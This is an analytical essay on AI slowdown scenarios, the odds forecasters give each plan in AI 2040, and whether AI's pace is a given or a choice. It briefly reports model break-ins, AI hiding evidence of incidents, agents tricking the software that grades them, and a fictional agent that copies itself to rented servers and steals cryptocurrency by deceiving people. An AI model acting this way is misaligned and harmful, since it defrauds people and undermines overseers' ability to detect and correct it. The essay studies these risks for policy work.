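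Such a rule works only if someone notices the incident. Hugging Face detected the July break-in itself, but Google's break-ins became public four months after they happened, and Anthropic had to search through many old test runs to find its own. In *AI 2027*, AI systems get better at hiding such evidence as they become more capable. Pauses that follow incidents may therefore become less likely just as AI becomes more dangerous. Anthropic's delay in November is more encouraging because the company acted on a standard it had set before any incident. OpenAI's warning about Astra's hacking ability likewise came from assessing the model's capabilities.

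Some scenarios assume that close rivals won't slow down first, which fits 2026 poorly. In the AI Futures Project's follow-up to *AI 2027*, none of three close American rivals wants to go first, but OpenAI and Anthropic did slow parts of their work first, with leads of no more than a few months. NeuroMorph, in the same story, is a better match because it becomes more cautious on its own after a fatal accident. Real companies also slowed down on their own, by amounts they could manage. Anthropic's six-week postponement of one training run was longer than the one-month slowdown that Lifland requires for Plan C, but Plan C means slowing all research when AI is close to automating it, and Anthropic's delay came earlier than that.

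The largest difference from *AI 2027* is the role of the American government. In the scenario, the government takes part in the decision to slow or race, but in 2026 the president refused to slow development, and companies made every decision to stop or restart. The next such decision is due in January 2027, when Anthropic must judge whether its security and alignment work is good enough to begin pretraining. A new Congress takes office the same month.

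## How likely the branches are

Five of *AI 2040*'s six authors have estimated how likely the United States is to follow each plan. Hamamoto, who checked the scenario's supplements on October 4, 2026, gives the lowest and highest estimates.

| Plan | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| D, race | 25% | 50% |
| C+, domestic regulation | 8% | 25% |
| C, leading company burns its lead | 10% | 20% |
| B, sabotage of China | 8% | 15% |
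| A, verified slowdown with China | 3% | 15% |
| S, shutdown | Part of "Other" | Part of "Other" |

Four of the five forecasters think the United States will probably not race at nearly full speed (Plan D). Larsen puts the chance of this at 50 percent, Kokotajlo and Dean each put it at 30, Greenblatt at 28 and Lifland at 25.

Any slowdown would probably be modest, so someone can believe that a slowdown is likely but that a long one is not. Each author gives Plans C and C+ at least 18 percent together, and Lifland estimates that those plans would lengthen a one-year takeoff by one to six months. Plan A, which would lengthen it by about five years, gets at most 15 percent.

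The five spent about a year on the same scenario and discussed the same evidence, so they could easily all be wrong in the same direction. The spread between their estimates is therefore not a margin of error. They disagree more about Plan A, where the highest estimate is five times the lowest, than about Plan D, where it is twice the lowest.

Plan A can be worth working toward despite its low odds. By Lifland's figures, moving 10 percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would raise the overall chance of avoiding AI takeover by nearly 5 points.

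### Why the odds for Plan A differ between accounts

The notes to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a late July 2026 podcast interview with Kokotajlo, put the likelihood of Plan A at 5 to 20 percent instead of 3 to 15 percent.

The first is that the podcast's range covers "Plan A (or something like it)", so it includes looser agreements that would not meet the scenario's full definition.

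The second is that Kokotajlo revised his estimates. On August 3, the host of a Lawfare podcast told Kokotajlo that he had raised Plan A from 15 to 18 percent after the Hugging Face break-in and lowered Plan D from 30 to 20, and Kokotajlo did not dispute it. The revision would bring the top of the range close to 20 percent. It would not change the bottom, which is another author's estimate, so the looser wording probably matters too. Hamamoto's October table still stops at 15 percent, so it leaves out the revision.

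The break-in led Kokotajlo to lower his probability of racing by ten points but to raise his probability of Plan A, which involves a treaty, by only three. The other seven points must have gone to the plans between racing and Plan A, to a shutdown, or to something outside the five plans.

### Who would be president

The odds also depend on when the choice arises. *AI 2040* puts it just after the 2028 election. On the August podcast, Kokotajlo said AI able to build its own successors would probably not arrive by the end of 2027 but probably would by 2030. On November 10, the AI Futures Project published a forecast update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

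If that is right, the decision falls to Trump, whose term runs until January 2029 and who has rejected slowing AI. There would be no election fought over AI beforehand, and little time to develop the monitoring equipment that Plan A needs. An earlier takeoff should therefore make Plan D more likely and Plan A less likely. The July estimates came too early to reflect this.

### Views from outside the group

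All these odds come from people who helped write the plans. Forecasters with no stake in Plan A might doubt the premise as well as the odds. For example, the typical superforecaster in METR's pilot survey thought AI progress was unlikely to triple in speed before 2029. The question was about speed, not policy, but anyone who shares that view would expect to reach 2029 without the emergency that makes the president choose in *AI 2040*.

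*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, is more favourable to the scenario. The reviewer, who had already analysed a similar pause, predicts that "fairly competent governments" would do something close to Plan A's broad outline, though he doubts many of its details. His forecast does not cover how likely governments at the time are to be fairly competent, which is much of the dispute.

To compare forecasts of "a pause" or "a treaty", people need to be answering the same question by the same date. For example, a forecasting platform could ask whether each of these will happen before January 1, 2030:

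- An American law limits the compute that companies may use to develop frontier models.
- Every American frontier company stops frontier training for at least 90 days.
- The United States and China sign a binding agreement that limits frontier training.
- Such an agreement is in force, and each country's inspectors have access to the other's data centres.

The last event, inspectors enforcing an agreement, can't be more likely than the one before it, because someone has to sign the agreement first. The first event could happen without any of the others. A person might reasonably give the first event a 35 percent chance and the last a 4 percent chance, so a headline reporting either number as "the chance of an AI slowdown" would mislead readers.

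### What tabletop exercises can show

In tabletop exercises like the roughly 25 that informed *AI 2027*, organisers describe a situation, players decide what their company or government does, and the organisers work out the consequences before the next round.

On the Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo described war games as a harder test than writing a scenario, because one player's job is to break the plan. His example was the Japanese navy's rehearsal for the Battle of Midway in 1942. In his account, the officer playing the Americans hid his fleet to the north and wrecked the Japanese one. The planners dismissed the result because they thought the Americans did not know the attack was coming. The Americans did know, and they used much the same tactic in the real battle.

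The Midway game was valuable because it exposed a move that the planners had not taken seriously. It could not show how likely the move was, since that depended on whether the Americans had learned of the attack. An AI exercise can likewise reveal that a president has an option nobody had considered, or that a treaty fails when one side refuses inspectors, without showing how likely the president is to take that option or a side is to refuse.

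Players' choices are weak evidence of what governments would do. A player who votes to shut down a company's best model doesn't lose a salary, a stake in the company or an election. Players know from the invitation that the subject is dangerous AI, whereas a real cabinet would hear about it alongside many other problems. The organisers also decide how strong the evidence of danger is and how close the rival is, which probably determines most votes.

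The number of games is also small. Suppose players chose to slow down in 5 of 25 games. Even if every player behaved as a real official would and the games were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 39 percent, which is a wider range than the five authors' disagreement about Plan D.

### Reasons to expect a slowdown

The strongest evidence that leaders might choose to slow down is that some already have, after alarming incidents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible for the July break-in was one the company used only internally. An incident can therefore happen, and become public, before outsiders have access to the model. This gives politicians a reason to care about internal research as well as products, and limits on internal research slow takeoff most.

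Support from inside the industry also removes an obstacle to slowing down. IFP counted over 1,300 company employees behind the July letter on pacing. Kokotajlo said on the Lawfare podcast that racing was "basically what the companies said they were going to do" until then. OpenAI and Anthropic broadly endorsed the letter, and he took their response as a statement that they did not want Plan D. But endorsing a future law places no constraint on a company until Congress writes one, and the companies may still fight over its details.

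The third argument is based on public opinion. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that large parts of the public are already "very anti-AI", and he expects many of them to favour a shutdown. He also thinks there is strong demand for domestic regulation whatever China does.

Hostility to AI does not necessarily lead people to support any of the plans, however. People who worry about their jobs, their electricity bills or a data centre next door may want to stop the companies without having a view on how fast frontier models should improve. Fist and colleagues warn that a backlash could produce badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. Such a ban would slow AI by limiting the growth of compute, but it would not include safety research or a way to check China. Public pressure could therefore make some slowdown more likely without making Plan A more likely.

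Politicians might also go further than they do in any of the plans. A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post noted that the United States once banned alcohol, and argued that if AI became the main issue, the candidate with the simplest answer would win. He expected that answer to be a government takeover of the AI companies, and complained that no plan included one. Plan B comes close with its merged national project. But no plan has a takeover that leads to a treaty or a shutdown, and such a sequence is easy to imagine after an election fought over AI.

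Political will can also appear quickly. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario agrees that there is too little now, but thinks people should prepare in case it suddenly arrives. He considers this unlikely, but one of the few ways the world might still get lucky. He also criticises Plan A as too weak on research, so his argument supports planning for a slowdown more than it supports Plan A.

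A leading country has selfish reasons to slow down. Kokotajlo contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which almost never endanger the country that owns them and are of little use to a president who wants to become a dictator. Advanced AI could turn on its makers or help one of them seize power at home. If American leaders come to believe this, they will want limits even without China's agreement, but otherwise they will see limits only as an advantage for China.

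### Reasons to expect a race

Competition is the most familiar argument against expecting a slowdown. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo summed up the attitude he had met at AI companies as a plan to build superintelligence before China does, "and then we will beat China". People who hold this view see the lead as the goal, so using it to make time for safety work has little appeal to them.

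Financial incentives also make a pause less likely. Kokotajlo estimates that automating the whole economy would bring in about $40 trillion a year, and says that OpenAI's revenue has grown about threefold a year. If revenue follows capability and keeps growing at that rate, a company that delays everything by six months will earn about 42 percent less than it otherwise would have, for as long as the growth lasts. Kokotajlo does not expect the industry's fastest growth rates to continue, but investors who do will resist even a short pause.

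Distrust between governments mostly affects the longer plans. The talks in Plans B and C end because the United States refuses to admit Chinese inspectors, though nothing technical forces it to refuse. An American president could allow the inspections, but would have to persuade Congress, the military and the companies that China would learn nothing important from the inspections.

Law is another obstacle. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog disputed its claim that the government could require companies to slow down today. No existing statute mentions compute shares, frontier training runs or caps on capability, and the reader thought new legislation would take longer than the forecasts allow. The reader who expected a takeover pointed to the Defense Production Act, which the fictional president uses in *AI 2027*. A president who wanted to slow the companies could try to stretch that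 law and let the courts decide, while one who did not could cite the lack of a statute as a reason to wait. The legal obstacle therefore matters most when political will is moderate.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected that a slowdown would delay useful inventions and give up the best tool for dealing with problems such as falling birth rates and weak productivity. Voters who have already benefited from AI may find this argument more convincing than a warning about systems that do not yet exist.

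Most arguments for a slowdown concern whether anyone will act, while most arguments against it concern whether the action will outlast the American lead over China. Together they favour short or partial limits, which fits the authors' estimate of up to 25 percent for Plan C+. Since August, the AI Futures Project has also put more effort into domestic rules.

### Detailed stories and broad classes

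Lifland told AXRP that the team wanted *AI 2027* to be as plausible as possible given how much detail it contained. More detail makes a scenario less likely to come true as written. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander suggested that readers treat it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. On that reading, there is about a one-in-five chance that events move at least that fast, and the committee's vote and the leaked memo would also have to happen.

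Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Halden slows down or pauses this year and a 70 percent chance that it races. The observer then adds details to the slowdown scenario.

| Story | Chance of the new detail | Chance of the whole story |
|---|---|---|
| Halden slows down or pauses in some way | | 30% |
| It does so because of the falsified results | 60% | 18% |
| It goes back to last year's model instead of pausing | 50% | 9% |
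| The rival races on and reaches the milestone first | 40% | 3.6% |

The last story has a chance of about 3.6 percent, although the observer gives a slowdown of some kind a 30 percent chance. Comparing that story with the 70 percent chance of any race would make racing look 19 times as likely as slowing down, when the observer thinks it is only a little over twice as likely. A fair comparison is between two broad classes or between two equally detailed stories. A race story with three equally uncertain details would have a chance of 8.4 percent, which is also a little over twice 3.6 percent.

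Multiplying chances can also make an outcome look too unlikely. In one version of this, which Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI calls the multiple-stage fallacy, a person lists many steps towards an outcome, gives each a modest probability and multiplies them into a tiny number. The person may overlook other routes to the same outcome, or estimate each step as if the earlier ones had not happened.

For example, suppose the United States has a 20 percent chance of seriously offering a treaty, and China would have a 20 percent chance of accepting one today. Multiplying these gives a 4 percent chance of a treaty. But an American government would probably make the offer only after events that had also frightened China's leaders. If China then had a 60 percent chance of accepting, the chance of a treaty would be 12 percent. The gap between 4 and 12 percent is about as large as the one between the most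 pessimistic and the more hopeful *AI 2040* authors on Plan A.

### When has a branch come true?

People can judge a forecast about a branch only if they agree afterwards which branch happened. *AI 2040* defines its branches clearly for typical cases but vaguely for borderline ones.

| Plan | What would count | Borderline case |
|---|---|---|
| A | America and China limit frontier AI, check each other and make research public | A verified treaty that keeps research secret |
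| B | America sabotages Chinese AI and uses the time for safety | Very strict export controls |
| C+ | Domestic rules slow American companies by at least two months | Amodei's 60- to 90-day waiting period |
| C | The leading company slows down by at least a month without such rules | Six weeks' delay to one training run |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed and spend at least 1 percent on safety | Racing with short pauses after incidents |
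| S | Frontier progress halts for at least a few years | A one-year pause that ends in a new deal |

The clearest problem is that the same American export controls could confirm either the Plan B or the Plan C+ forecast, depending on which description a judge used. On the Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo described very strict controls on chip exports as a moderate version of Plan B, but Hamamoto's summary of the supplement puts export controls under Plan C+.

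Judging whether Plan C or C+ has happened also requires knowing how fast the companies would have gone otherwise. Nobody can observe that, so anyone judging it would have to rely on a model. Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day waiting period would cause a delay of about two months, which is the threshold for Plan C+. A small revision to the AI Futures Model could therefore change whether a law that Congress had passed counted as a slowdown.

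Governments rarely regulate speed for its own sake. Kokotajlo distinguishes rules meant to slow progress from safety rules that slow companies as a side effect, but he groups the two together when he compares the plans. A forecaster who counts only deliberate slowdowns would give lower odds for the same future.

Governments can also move between plans. A country might race in 2028, regulate its companies in 2029 and sign a treaty in 2030. Whether that history counts as Plan D, C+ or A depends on when someone scores it. The simplest remedy is to choose the scoring moment in advance, such as the day AI first fully automates AI research, and record which limits are in force then. Under that rule, the pauses of 2026 would not determine the plan, because they came earlier.

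Some futures fit no row in the table. Kokotajlo noted that the plans leave out a country that slows down alone and hopes its rival will follow. Another commenter on Astral Codex Ten wanted to read more about a world in which AI's ability to improve itself stalls. In that world, companies could race as hard as in Plan D and still progress slowly, so a scorer who looked only at the pace of AI would wrongly record a decision to slow down.

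## Whether pace should be treated as given or as chosen

If AI stalls for technical reasons, progress is slow even when every company races. Two scenario sets for policymakers include such a stall, and they differ in how much anyone in them can change the pace of AI.

### A pace that Britain cannot change

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British government departments five futures to test their plans against. The office began with six "critical uncertainties", important factors that are hard to predict, including capability and global cooperation. It gave each factor a scale from 1 to 5 covering the plausible outcomes for 2030, and combined positions on the scales into contrasting futures. The first version, from 2023, had five factors, and the extremes alone gave 32 combinations. The office cut these to 13, and experts voted for the final five scenarios.

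| Scenario | Progress in capabilities by 2030 | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Medium |
| Open Frontier | Slows | Low |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | High |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | Low |
| Take-Off | Accelerates sharply | Low |

Progress slows after 2028 in both of the slow scenarios, though AI in 2030 is still much more capable than it was in 2026. In Slow Burn, compute is short, current designs reach their limits and good data for specialised work is scarce. In Open Frontier, a geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and leaves developers without enough chips. Governments cause the slowdown in Open Frontier, but nobody in the scenario chooses slower AI, and to a British official it would look much like a technical limit.

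The office leaves out any action by the British government and does not estimate how likely each future is. Other governments do act, but even at the top of the cooperation scale, countries still compete and agree only on shared standards for governing AI, so a joint slowdown like Plan A in *AI 2040* falls outside the scale.

### A technical stall and a diplomatic pause

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* treats pace as given in one scenario, Plateau, while in others governments try to influence it. In Plateau, developers have used up the good text on the internet, and synthetic data is expensive and works badly. AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks. Investors become cautious as the economy weakens.

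FrontierAI, a fictional company, gambles in 2027 on a training run with five times more compute than any public model has used. In one ending, the new agent is only slightly better, and investment collapses. In the other, the run succeeds, and a rival matches it four months later. FrontierAI's leaders choose to start the run, but the ending depends on whether it succeeds, which nobody chooses.

Governments do more in the Diplomacy scenario. FrontierAI's agent, Nova, copies itself to rented servers and collects about $140,000, mainly by tricking people and emptying their cryptocurrency wallets. The American president asks companies to pause deployments, but work on capabilities resumes after a summit in 2028. The next year a cautious company, EthosAI, asks the American and Chinese governments to ban all models above a certain capability, including those that companies use only internally.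 Neither leader will stop research at home, because each fears the other would pull ahead. They agree only to keep companies from releasing more capable models to the public.

That agreement restricts releases but lets research continue. In one ending, researchers learn to detect when a model is being deceptive. A treaty then lets licensed companies advance up to a threshold that member countries review every year, much like the rising ceiling in Plan A. In the other ending, developers switch to models whose reasoning people cannot read. Outside researchers cannot get access to the withheld models, and safety work falls behind. The same agreement leads to both endings, which differ largely in whether safety research succeeds.

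The scenarios' numerical assumptions combine the two treatments of pace. The Centre for Future Generations assumes that compute for the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau, 3.25-fold in both Diplomacy and Arms Race, and 3.5-fold in Take-off, the fastest scenario. Three years at those rates would make the largest run 16 times as big in Plateau and 43 times as big in Take-off, although the Centre assumes that growth weakens over time. Political events then interrupt the trends. An AI incident sharply slows compute growth in Diplomacy, and an invasion of Taiwan slows it in one ending of Arms Race.

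A writer who sets the pace of a scenario first also decides part of its politics. The Centre discarded futures that had an arms race but no automated AI research, because it doubted that governments would make AI a security priority without the rapid gains that such research brings.

### Reasons to take pace as given

A writer who fixes the pace in advance doesn't have to guess what a president or chief executive will do. Such guesses are unreliable, and *AI 2040* was itself written by people who disagree widely about the chance of Plan A.

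A fixed pace also makes it possible to compare policies fairly. A department comparing two retraining schemes needs to test both against the same job losses, because otherwise it couldn't tell whether the scheme or the pace of AI progress made the difference. The Government Office for Science leaves British policy out of its scenarios for this reason. This loses little, since Britain has much less influence over frontier AI than the United States or China.

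Some limits on pace also apply whatever anyone decides. Epoch AI used figures from mid-2025 to estimate how long a company has to wait for each larger amount of compute.

| What the company needs | Approximate investment | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
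| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| An upgraded chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch's best guess was that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of waiting. OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but the longer waits would delay it to about 2035. Scarcer compute would slow AI progress, although training runs could still grow fivefold a year for another year or two because companies can move chips from other uses. Epoch accepted that each tenfold increase might add only four months.

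### Reasons to treat pace as a choice

Decisions also explain part of the slowdown Epoch AI forecasts. It expects investors to pay for one tenfold increase at a time and see whether it makes money before they pay for the next, so each step is a choice to continue. Lead times can change too. Elon Musk's xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was typical, and Epoch thinks enough political will could shorten other projects.

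Few people decide whether to slow, pause or race. The Government Office for Science expects a handful of large companies to keep dominating frontier AI until 2030, and the supply of advanced chips also depends on a few companies and countries. When only a few companies are near the frontier, two or three boards can change the pace of the whole field. A writer could treat pace as a trend if thousands of small firms set it, because one firm's decision would then hardly matter.

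Forecasters can hide these choices by assuming full speed without saying so. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that automates coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Readers could easily have taken this as the date when he expected such AI to exist. Later that year the AI Futures Project admitted that it had been unclear about whether its forecasts allowed for government action to slow AI. Its supplementary materials had implied that they did, but the forecasters had thought little about the question, and some had assumed the opposite. The group now forecasts what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which it considers more informative than guessing the chances of various slowdowns.

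The condition matters because most of the *AI 2040* authors who gave odds think the United States will probably not race at nearly full speed.

Suppose a forecaster thinks that a milestone has a 50 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2030 at full speed, 35 percent under modest limits and 5 percent under a verified treaty. If those three policies have chances of 40, 45 and 15 percent, the overall chance is

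$$0.40 \times 0.50 + 0.45 \times 0.35 + 0.15 \times 0.05 = 0.365$$

A newspaper that reported "50 percent by 2030" would be describing only the race.

Forecasters can also mix the two kinds of estimate. A 2023 draft report on takeoff speeds, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave about a 40 percent chance that AI would need more than five years to go from being able to do 20 percent of the economy's mental work to being able to do all of it. One reason was that people might deliberately slow down. The report also estimated that superintelligence would probably follow in less than a year unless humanity chose to go slower. Anyone who added the two periods would count possible slowdowns in the first and ignore them in the second.

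### How climate researchers separate the two

Climate researchers faced this problem earlier. Emissions in 2060 will depend on population, income and technology, and on laws not yet passed. In the 2010s, researchers separated these influences by developing the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five accounts of how population, wealth, cities and energy use might develop. By definition, the SSPs include no new climate policy. According to the *SSP Study Protocol* from IIASA, a research institute in Austria, modellers can derive both a baseline and versions with mitigation (measures that cut emissions) from each pathway. These versions differ only in policy, so comparing them shows what the policy achieves.

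Researchers can standardise the policies as well. *A new scenario framework for climate change research* (Kriegler 2014) describes "shared climate policy assumptions", which set out the goals, instruments and obstacles of climate measures. Teams that share these assumptions can compare their results, which they could not do if one team assumed a worldwide carbon tax and another assumed that half the world would refuse to join.

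*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) follows this approach. It starts with the emissions of the five pathways without added policy and imposes cuts on them. It also mentions newer work that models political and social processes directly, so some climate researchers are beginning to relax the separation.

A baseline that assumes no policy becomes a poor prediction once governments act. *GCMagicc v1* (2026), which presents a program that quickly imitates slower climate models, describes the old high-emission pathways as implausible under current policies. Only a major reversal, against the economic forces that favour renewable energy, could bring them back. The old pathways can still show how much difference policy has made.

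### What carries over to AI

The same method works for Halden, the fictional company whose next milestone needs 24 months of unaided research. Its new model might triple the speed of research, or it might be no better at research than last year's model, which speeds it up 1.5 times. The directors can choose the policy but not which of these is true. The table gives the months to the milestone.

| | No limit | Last year's model only | Six-month pause |
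|---|---|---|---|
| The new model triples research speed | 8 | 16 | 14 |
| The new model is no better than last year's | 16 | 16 | 22 |

Pausing loses six months in both rows. Following the rule about last year's model loses eight months if the new model is powerful and none if it isn't. A scenario set with only one row would miss this difference, and a set with only one column would make it look as if the directors had no choice.

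The AI Futures Project now works in roughly this way, forecasting progress at full speed and separately estimating how much particular policies would delay it. But its baseline assumes the fastest feasible progress, whereas the climate baselines, the SSPs, describe what people might do without climate policy. Companies sometimes go slower without any law requiring it, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. A writer who borrows the climate method for AI must therefore decide whether to count voluntary pauses and existing controls on chip exports as part of the baseline or as policies.

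Climate forecasters also have an advantage over AI forecasters, because temperature responds slowly to emissions. Phella, Gabriel and Martins (2025), in *Taking the Highway or the Green Road?*, forecast temperatures up to 2050. Their forecast assuming high emissions and no mitigation was close to their forecast with no assumed pathway. With strong mitigation, temperatures stayed below the no-pathway forecast only after 2040. A planner can therefore treat warming over the next decade as given with little error. AI research responds much faster to a change in computing power, because a company that loses four fifths of its chips runs fewer experiments the same day.

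AI also changes the conditions that determine its own pace. It speeds up the research that improves it, earns the money that pays for chips and can frighten voters into demanding limits. Climate researchers leave the effects of warming out of the SSPs, so population and wealth develop as if the climate did no damage. A similar simplification in an AI scenario would remove most of what matters. If a writer holds society fixed while AI advances, nobody in the scenario has a new reason to slow it down.

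AI baselines also go out of date sooner. The SSPs have been in use for over a decade, while the British government developed its first AI scenarios in 2023, published them in 2025 and replaced them in 2026.

### Choices within technical limits

The pace of AI is partly given and partly chosen, because decisions can change it only within limits set by technology. There is far more scope to slow AI quickly than to speed it up. Epoch's waiting times support this for speeding up, since a government that orders a new chip factory today will wait four or five years for it. A government with access to a data centre, however, can have the chips there switched off within days. Even then AI would improve a little, because companies would find better ways to use the models they have.

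Technical limits also depend on earlier decisions. In Plateau, companies still train enormous models in 2026, after the economy has weakened, because investors had already paid for the data centres. A writer can reasonably treat the maximum pace of AI development as given over a single year, but over ten years it depends mostly on which factories, power plants and data centres people decide to build.

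Whether to treat pace as given also depends on who will use the scenarios. A British department is right to plan for a pace it cannot set, but the same scenarios would leave out the most important decision for an American president, which is whether to slow, pause or race.

### Slowing down as an option held in reserve

IFP avoids choosing whether to treat pace as given or chosen, because its "if-then" limits would apply only once companies crossed a set threshold. People who expect AI to stall and people who expect a rapid takeoff could both accept this, because the first group thinks the limits would never apply. The proposal resembles Halden's rule about last year's model, under which nothing is lost if the new model is no better.

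IFP developed the approach after examining the July 2026 letter on pacing. It found some empirical support for the claim that companies are close to automating their research, but the claims that this would be dangerous and that pacing is a good remedy rested more on qualitative arguments. IFP therefore recommended preparing for a slowdown without starting one yet.

IFP argues that near-term measures should target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and should interfere as little as possible with the spread of existing AI. They should be worth having even if the risks turn out to be small, and should avoid putting cautious companies at a disadvantage or creating a regulator that is easy to misuse. IFP's proposals include a data centre whose use outsiders can fully verify and at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's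 AI testing body. IFP's version of pacing aims to prevent a constant series of sudden leaps, but AI might still improve much faster under it than it does now.

An option is useful only if someone can tell when to use it, and measurements of AI progress may conflict. IFP reports that Anthropic's tests suggested its Mythos models had moved onto a faster trend, while Epoch's independent measurements showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. If a law had used a general acceleration in AI progress as its threshold, the government would have had to decide which measurement to believe.

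The option can also expire. IFP itself asks how long policymakers would have to act if progress is exponential, and notes that the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028. Monitoring equipment for an international agreement would take one to two years to develop, so a government that started only when a company crossed the threshold might not have it until takeoff was nearly over.

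When a company crosses the threshold in an if-then rule, someone still has to enforce it. Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause was such a rule. The Centre for Future Generations was very unsure whether a company that crossed a threshold in its own safety policy without the required protections would pause or find a way to continue. A scenario with an if-then rule therefore needs two branch points, one for whether a company crosses the threshold and another for whether anyone enforces the rule.

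### Recommendations that readers take for forecasts

The Government Office for Science distinguishes between possible, plausible, probable and preferred futures. A reader can't easily tell which of these a story with dated events describes, since a preferred 2035 and a probable one can contain the same kinds of events.

Even a scenario meant as a prediction, such as *AI 2027*, can differ from what its authors expect. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team kept the scenario's date after Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, partly because changing it would have been annoying. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published an explanation of how its forecasts had changed since then, subtitled "Correcting common misunderstandings".

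The confusion does more harm when the pace in a story comes from a policy. A reader who mistakes Plan A for a forecast might conclude that superintelligence is safely far off, and see no need to campaign for the treaty that delays it. Reading a race ending as advice might lead someone to conclude that a company should race. Writers can reduce both errors by stating whether each factor that sets the pace is an assumption, a prediction or a proposal.

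### Scenarios that change the decisions they describe

The people who set the pace of AI read forecasts about it. The *AI 2027* team reports that almost a million people visited its website within a few weeks, and that team members spoke about the scenario at OpenAI.

People can make a forecast come true by acting on it. If leaders in Washington and Beijing each read that the other will race, each has a stronger reason to race. In the Centre for Future Generations' Arms Race, projections that the United States could have superhuman AI before 2029 help convince China's president that he must act quickly. He proposes a pause in military AI linked to Taiwan, the United States refuses because it could not verify one, and in one ending he invades. In Plateau, after a disappointing training run, the head of FrontierAI remarks that a new "AI winter" may be starting. His remark sends AI shares plunging,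 and start-ups lose their funding.

A forecast can also prevent what it describes. Suppose the chance of a race would be 80 percent if nobody published a forecast. Suppose also that politicians are frightened by published forecasts and lower the real chance by 5 percentage points for every 10 points a forecast gives to racing. Publishing 80 percent would then reduce the real chance to 40 percent. Only a forecast of about 53 percent would be accurate, because 80 minus half of 53 is about 53. A forecaster who wanted to prevent a race would do better to publish 80 percent, even though that forecast would be inaccurate.

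Scenarios that treat the pace of AI development as given can also influence decisions, though less visibly. The Government Office for Science hopes that departments will use its set of scenarios as a shared baseline. Officials who work only with such scenarios will get practice at adapting to AI, but little at considering whether Britain could persuade other countries to slow its development.

Forecasters can reduce these problems by making a separate forecast for each policy, but each forecast can be checked only if its policy is followed. Suppose a group predicts that AI will automate its own research by 2028 if nobody slows it down. If governments heed the warning and slow AI down, nobody can check whether the prediction was correct. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume the fastest feasible progress, a condition that the pauses of 2026 have already slightly broken. If a milestone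 arrives six months after the project's median date, the pauses might explain some of the delay and ordinary forecasting error the rest. Unless the project states in advance how many months it will attribute to each slowdown, it could use the pauses to excuse any late arrival.
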